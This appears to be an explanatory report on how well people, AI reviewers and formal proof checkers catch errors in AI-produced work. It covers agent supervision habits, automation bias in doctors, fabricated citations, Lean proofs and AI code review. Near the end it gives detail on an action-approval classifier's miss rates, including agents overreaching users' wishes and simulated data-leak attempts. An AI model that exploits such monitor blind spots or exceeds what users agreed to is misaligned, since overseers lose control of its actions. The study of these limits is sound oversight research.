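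Experienced users may instead have mostly stopped watching the agent work. They interrupt more than less experienced users, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone was following the work. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can notice that Claude is slow without reading anything it has done. Anthropic also says experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

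The two rising averages may also come from different people. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on automatic approval, with interruptions in only 2% of turns, and the other 60% use manual approval, with interruptions in 14%. If the sessions are equally long, the overall rate is about 9%, which matches Anthropic's figure, even though hardly anyone is supervising the automatic sessions. The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

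Wu and colleagues' survey gives some support to the less flattering interpretation. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest.

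Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and that people may have moved their attention from requests to the agent's output. This is a fair defence of approving a routine test, but it is less convincing for the 21% who often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look. The survey relies on self-reports, however, and cannot show whether people who approved a request unread then watched what the agent did.

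The two readings lead to different predictions, which better data could test.

| Measurement | If users supervise selectively | If users have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in automatically approved sessions | Common, especially on hard tasks | Rare |
| Timing of interruptions | Close to risky actions | Unrelated to risk |
| Response to a harmless action that looks dangerous | Experienced users usually stop it | Experienced users usually let it finish |
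| Damage that comes to light later, on equally hard tasks | No more than among new users | More than among new users |

Anthropic could probably answer the first two questions from logs it already has. Answering the third would require volunteers working on their own projects, because people may behave differently in a test environment. Researchers would also need to follow the same people as they gain experience. The tester study gives good reason to doubt that people read individual requests carefully, but it did not test people who let an agent run and watch its output. Some experienced users probably supervise well and others hardly at all, and the published averages do not show how many are in each group.

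### Where to put the friction

People use agents to save time, and each stop to check an agent's work reduces that saving. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and its owner spends ten seconds checking each one, supervision takes almost three hours. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the owner could spend two minutes on each of the 8 irreversible actions and finish in about a quarter of an hour. But picking the right 8 is hard. Anthropic's estimate came from a model that assessed actions individually, and an action that changes nothing, such as reading a password file, can still be the first step in a leak.

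Developers seem to want this kind of selective attention. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and 59% of the answers about what would justify more autonomy cited at least one of these qualities.

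Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should stop at "control points", where it has to choose between approaches or commit to one, so that the user can redirect the work before the agent carries out the whole plan. This is less useful when the agent has misread the goal and doesn't recognise that it has a choice to make. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, but the agent built a single page with infinite scrolling. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

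They also propose that agents show which files an action will touch, keep a readable record of what they did and make it easy to undo. Only 20% of their respondents logged or audited agents' actions, so better records would fill a gap. They have not yet tested whether previews lead to better decisions or only make people more confident in decisions they would have made anyway. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make people forget an email or a blog post they have read. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, does not let his agent send messages to other people without his approval.

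Passi and Singh want builders to deliberately add friction at points where a person can inspect or stop the work. Anthropic warns against rules that would make people approve every action, because such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. These positions are compatible if the stops are few and well chosen. Passi and Singh add that the employer has to decide who may halt an agent and give that person the time and training to do it.

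Vorwerck's article, which Anthropic published to promote its product, describes users who adjust how closely they supervise an agent. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when an agent reviews a colleague's code. For the rest of his work, he often runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One night he started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m., producing three pull requests. If nobody was watching overnight, his safeguards were the limits he had set the evening before, the automated check on each action and whatever review he gave the pull requests in the morning.

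## How well do people find errors in finished AI work?

A person reviewing an agent's finished work usually has the result and some record of how the agent reached it. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving them work containing errors the researchers already know about.

### Checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and shows a running record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

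In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They and the agent ordered a pizza correctly in eight of nine completed attempts. Half of the ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers were wrong. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none found the right figure.

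In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed an incorrect log. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries of finished answers: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable citations, and a specification that listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

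| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

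For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the specification to the full record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
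| Average time when a participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made 48 judgments with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary record and the same number with the new display. The gain came from their rejecting two fewer right answers. The new display made participants somewhat faster and more confident, but it did not measurably increase the share of errors they found.

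The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real improvement, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. One possible explanation for the rise is that the display's notes, which the researchers wrote by hand, followed the agent's own account. When the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it.

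The 54% catch rate may also overstate how many errors people find in practice. Participants had about five minutes per answer and free use of the browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Psychologists first described it in aviation. Most of the recent experiments on professionals come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers.

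*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

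Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference arose in the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

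The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because the trial had no group working without AI. Physicians given bad advice may have done worse because the advice misled them, or only because they lacked the help the other group received. The mammography study compared readers with and without a wrong suggestion more directly, and readers did worse with the wrong suggestion.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians, nearly all dermatologists, answered each question alone before they saw the AI's answer and its sources. Comparing the physicians' answers before and after shows where the AI helped and where it did harm. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

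The trouble came with the citations. Before deciding, each physician judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer.

| | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician at first wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong, physician at first right: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

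These physicians checked the sources, as careful reviewers are supposed to, and most gave up a right answer when a source seemed to back a wrong one. The groups in the lower row are small, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may be harder. Still, a reviewer who asks only whether a source seems to fit will be least able to catch a wrong answer that looks well supported.

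Forming their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion may have protected the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study from deferring to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. People reviewing finished AI work nearly always see the AI's answer before forming their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

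Some of this can be fixed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's advice, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and saw a coloured rating of each piece of advice, which averaged the verdicts of three other language models. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. Warning physicians about bad advice would help, but the ratings can do that only if the models producing them can recognise bad advice.

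### Recruiters and bankers who overruled the AI

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, found the opposite failing. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game of trust with money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

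About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

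But the advice still shaped the outcome. People who decided without AI advice somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. So a group of reviewers can ignore most of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, if they do not specifically override the biased ones. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore argues that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

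The experiment used a simple statistical model and stakes of a few euros, and hiring someone to do sums only loosely resembles real hiring. But interviews with 13 of the participants suggest a reason for the result that would also apply in real offices. They saw their role as representing their employer, had no feedback on whether earlier decisions had been right, and wanted guidance on when to overrule an AI. An instruction to "review" the output doesn't provide that feedback or guidance.

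### Does adding a person improve the result?

Reviewers can be useful even if they miss many errors, as long as they catch more than they introduce. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in a 2024 meta-analysis, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

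That comparison is demanding. A person may do much better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone, because each time they overrule a stronger AI, they are more likely to be wrong than right. The pooled experiments also predate today's models.

Medical trials since then mostly fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 took longer and managed patients better than physicians without it, but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion, but again they did not outperform the AI.

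Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, against 82.6% for the physicians who used it. Physicians kept their own right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI was right. The idea that a physician's supervision may sometimes lower accuracy had reached the medical mainstream by August 2026, with a warning in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA.

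These trials undermine the assumption that review by a qualified person can only improve the result. They do not show that a hospital would do better without doctors, because the "AI alone" score depends on someone having already examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and typed them up. An average score also counts every error equally, so it might understate the value of a reviewer who catches few errors but the most dangerous ones.

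### References that nobody looked up

Invented references take almost no skill to find, since a reader can usually expose one by searching for its title. Yet *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up.

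Both the authors and the volunteer reviewers could have caught the false references before the conference accepted the papers. The authors should have opened the works they cited. Reviewers look mainly at the argument and the experiments, and the reference list is the part they are most likely to take on trust. The figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't measure how many false references reviewers caught, and a paper with two of them may still contain sound research.

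Naito also cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. A paper with three reviews may therefore have had fewer than three human readers.

A similar failure occurred in a report that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in 2025, covered the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that do not exist and quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it named. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed in October to refund part of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

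Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before delivery, and officials could have checked them before publication. Instead, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic with no part in the contract, checked them. He knew the field well enough to find the citations suspicious. Lawyers have similarly submitted invented citations to judges.

An extra layer of review adds less than it seems to when reviewers rely on each other. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, 16% get past both. If the second only skims the work because the first has already approved it, closer to 40% get through. A client who pays a well-known firm expects to be able to skim its work, which is why the firm's own check mattered most.

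### When the reviewer is wrong

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows the right answer. In theoretical physics, that somebody recently turned out to be mistaken on several problems.

For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. The researchers gave agents the problems without hints and compared their final answers with the specialists'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of 50 right for about $2.30 each.

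Astra's first score was lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked it wrong on several further problems. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's. The one remaining failure was a problem that asked for an equation to produce a given curve, which no agent solved.

The specialists had taken care in working through the problems in their own areas, some with help from AI. People rechecked their solutions only when another capable solver disagreed. This procedure would miss any mistake that a specialist and Astra both made, because their answers would agree and nobody would have a reason to reopen the problem. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions were faulty, so readers cannot work out an error rate for experts from their paper.

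This case will become more common as models improve. Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 2% wrong, the human answer key is wrong on 5%, and the mistakes are independent.

- On 19 answers, the AI is wrong and the key is right.
- On 49 answers, the key is wrong and the AI is right.
- On one answer, both are wrong.

A reviewer who settles every disagreement in favour of the answer key removes 19 errors and introduces 49. A reviewer who always sides with the AI does better on average but is no longer checking the work. The useful response to a disagreement is to work the problem again, as Chandra and colleagues did. This also takes the most time, and the people who can do it are in short supply. Most reviewers can't do it at all, because they have only the AI's answer and no independent solution to compare it with.

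### How many errors slip through

The number of errors that get past review is

M = V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of outputs, p is the share that contain an error and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Naito uses this formula to argue that better models can leave institutions with more undetected errors, because cheap output raises V. The experiments suggest that a value of 60% for d is reasonable for attentive people with a few minutes per item, and perhaps a little kind to them.

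| Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Errors that slip through | Per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 60% | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 40% | 150 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 6% | 235 | 23.5 |

Between the top two rows, the model's error rate halves but the organisation produces ten times as much, so five times as many errors reach the public. To keep that number at 20, reviewers would have to catch 92% of errors, or the error rate would have to fall to 0.5%.

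The third row is based on the assumption that reviewers become less careful when the AI makes fewer errors. A reviewer who finds an error in every fortieth item has less reason to keep looking than one who finds an error in every twentieth. Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. The trials with doctors cannot test this, because half of the cases contained planted errors. Repetition may also make reviewers less careful, as with the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among testers of its coding agent.

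In the last row, the organisation has no more reviewers than before. They have time to read only a tenth of the outputs properly, so they catch 60% of the errors in that tenth, or 6% of all errors. Even the rate of uncaught errors is now higher than at the start, although the model is twice as good.

Whether the total or the rate matters depends on the work. A customer who orders one translation cares about the chance that it is wrong, which is halved in the second row. Naito has in mind fields such as patents, litigation and science, where others build on each item and a single bad one can do lasting damage. In 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial because of one paper whose data nobody could verify. In such fields, a lower rate helps little if ten times as many papers arrive.

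### From single suggestions to long tasks

In most of these experiments, a person judges one suggestion, such as a diagnosis or a choice between two applicants. An agent that works for hours may make hundreds of choices and deliver a single result. If a task has 20 steps that matter and the agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each, about 18% of runs will contain at least one serious error. When a run contains one such error, a reviewer who has time to check only five of the steps will miss the faulty step three times out of four, unless something indicates where to look.

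Long tasks also make impractical the defence that worked best for Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who could answer the question before they saw the AI's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants could redo a web search in five minutes, but reviewers are unlikely to repeat a night's work to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. If that holds outside medicine, reviewers will be most likely to trust the work they are least able to check.

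People checking finished AI work may not have the records they need to find errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer looking at a small code change after all the tests have passed. The reviewer cannot tell from the change whether a second run would give the same result, whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered, or which of the agent's decisions were riskiest. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

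Long tasks also have some advantages for reviewers. A reviewer can run a program, test it on awkward inputs and ask the agent to explain its work, none of which is possible with a mammogram rating. Software teams also have automatic tests and colleagues who know the code, and bug reports did not rise significantly at the firms that Chen and Stratton followed. A five-minute experiment with one reader may therefore underestimate the share of errors that a well-run engineering team would catch.

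The habits that the experiments found will probably carry over to real reviews better than the percentages will. The aquarium answers that contained a guessed price looked as orderly as the single-fly result in Passi and Singh's fieldwork, which the team caught when they reviewed the run. A study could measure how often people catch such errors by giving reviewers agent runs of several hours, with errors as rare as they are in practice. It would be slow and expensive, because the participants would have to be experts and most of what they read would be correct.

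## Can AI systems or formal proof do the checking instead?

People who review AI work miss errors because they run out of time, lose concentration or trust an answer that looks orderly. A program that applies fixed rules to every line has none of these problems. The strongest argument for leaving the checking to software comes from mathematics, where a computer can determine whether a proof is valid.

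### What Lean checks

Lean, which dates from 2013, is a proof assistant, a program in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

A theorem in Lean has a statement, which gives the assumptions and the conclusion, and a proof, which must derive the conclusion from the assumptions. A small core program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so one from an unreliable AI model is as good as any other once it passes. But the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it. In that project, engineers had Claude Code help write the Lean code and reviewed the statements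 themselves.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short version that looks right and that Lean accepts as well formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

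Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone wrote n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, the kernel would accept Fermat's seventeenth-century proof of that case.

Mistakes of this kind are common. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a library of formal proofs in economics and computation, reports that the most common problems found so far were mismatches between the formal statement and the paper. Sometimes the code assumed a claim that it should have proved. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four experts in optimisation compared its statements with 20 papers and found 21 discrepancies, although Lean had accepted every proof.

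*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises Buzzard's four tests for a Lean proof. The statement must match a version that mathematicians trust, the code must compile cleanly, the theorem proved must be exactly the one stated, and an independent kernel must accept the proof. The last test guards against faults in Lean itself, which has had at least one bug of the kind that could let a false proof through. Computers can run the last three tests, but the first needs somebody who knows what the mathematics is supposed to mean.

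### Short statements and long ones

The more of a formal statement other people have already checked, the less a person has to read. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The proof's formal statement leaves little room for a trick because it is nine lines long and takes the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's library, which human experts check carefully.

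News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof after running computer checks. Explaining the argument to other mathematicians remained a separate task.

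The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom Math is a much harder case. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that matter, including those of the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would probably have made the classification false, and then no proof would have compiled. This is good evidence against most mistakes in the definitions, but not against one that makes the theorem easier to prove.

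Running the check can also take more memory than the checker has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until he could see it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The company whose work he was checking therefore supplied the computer for the check. This matters less than it would in an audit of a company's accounts, because anyone else with a large enough machine can repeat the check.

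### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

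OpenAI set up the work by giving the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Most of the papers therefore can't have had much supervision. Exceptions include the zeta function result, which did not follow the standard procedure and whose write-up a person edited for readability. Only ten of the proofs were released with their prompts, so outsiders can see little of the setup.

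OpenAI also paid for the computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, the 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000. If each unsuccessful attempt cost as much, all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

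The checking was less complete. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have issues and promised to fix them quickly. That left the first outside check of more than half the papers to any mathematician willing to read them. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further papers that had needed repairs, which they describe as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

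None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. That alone is weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because most papers in the release had no Lean proof and a single error led to all three withdrawals. The better reason to expect Lean to catch a sign error is that its kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Errors can also spread from paper to paper in a release like this one. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

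Lean may not have checked a paper's main theorem even if the paper has Lean code attached. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. He says he has no reason to think that the remaining papers would fail his tests, but that people haven't run all of the tests yet.

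Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, gives a harsher account and treats the 38 cases as part of a wider problem. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich audited work from OpenAI and Axiom Math, along with 29 other AI-assisted proofs, and found many papers that did not match their code, including several that described a different method from the one the code used. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is less worried about such cases because the theorem still holds. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn how the proof works may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

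A paper and its code can differ because they are produced in separate steps. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that for ten results OpenAI published in August, the model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean.

Vechev says there are not enough human experts to check such proofs, which are also very hard to read. His group built a system called HumanLean to produce more readable formal versions, and human reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers. Even if a quarter of the system's output had a mismatch, a sample this small would contain none about 8% of the time. De Moura doubts that another AI tool will solve the problem.

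Lean also can't show whether a result matters. Leech and colleagues note that the release covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that ranking too. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026) defends the results in *The Mathocalypse*, because he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results, which would cover a little of the cost of checking and absorbing them.

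### The Yang–Mills committee

Some problems have no existing formal statement to compare with the code. Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, and half of a Millennium Prize problem is to prove that its quantum version exists as consistent mathematics. OpenAI took a Lean proof of existence to five senior physicists and mathematicians, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

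In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November the committee was comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

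The theorem that OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. It took people with decades of experience in the subject to notice this. The committee then wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and accepted the result as correct.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because missing citations don't affect whether a proof is valid. Readers still depend on people who know the literature to tell them what is new in a proof and whose ideas made it possible.

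Physicists argued over the committee's decision to hold back OpenAI's files while it checked them. The committee still favors a short hold before release, but thinks the physics community should set the policy, ideally through a professional society. Until then, it will immediately publish what it receives and mark it as unassessed. The committee did not expect or request OpenAI's claim, and it plans to recruit more experts to help with later claims.

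### AI reviewers of code

Formal proof can't check most work because there is no theorem to prove. A program can lose data or confuse its users in ways that nobody thought to rule out beforehand, so programmers rely on tests and review, and AI now often does the reviewing. Kerner reports on the survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, ran with CodeRabbit's sponsorship. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote.

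Many of these teams probably use AI review in addition to human review. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. That review can be shallow, though, as 58% said that reviewers understand what the code is for but not every detail, and 11% said that reviewers mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

Three-quarters of respondents always or usually have a person verify the problems that an AI reviewer flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch bugs the AI reviewer missed, because nobody checks the code it didn't flag. A team could estimate how many bugs get through by counting the defects that reach its customers, but only 22% of respondents said their organisations do that.

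CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without a human reviewer. It records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reads that engineer's changes until their record improves. CodeRabbit sells AI review, so it has an incentive to describe its methods favourably, but judging reviewers by what later breaks is still sensible.

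### How often an AI checker misses

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action without asking its user. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

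Seventeen per cent of 52 is only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a classifier to detect too.

At these rates, if an agent attempted 10,000 actions, 20 of which overreached, the classifier would stop about 40 harmless actions and 17 bad ones, and let three bad ones through. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse, refusing only about 14% of the dangerous commands planted among their requests, although the two tests used different actions. Anthropic says that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

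In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The formal proofs had a similar weakness. The software could handle the technical part but had only a short or ambiguous record of what somebody wanted.

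### Judging research

Research proposals are even harder to check, because the only way to test one is to do the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good ideas for AI safety research from weaker ones. Each model judged which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

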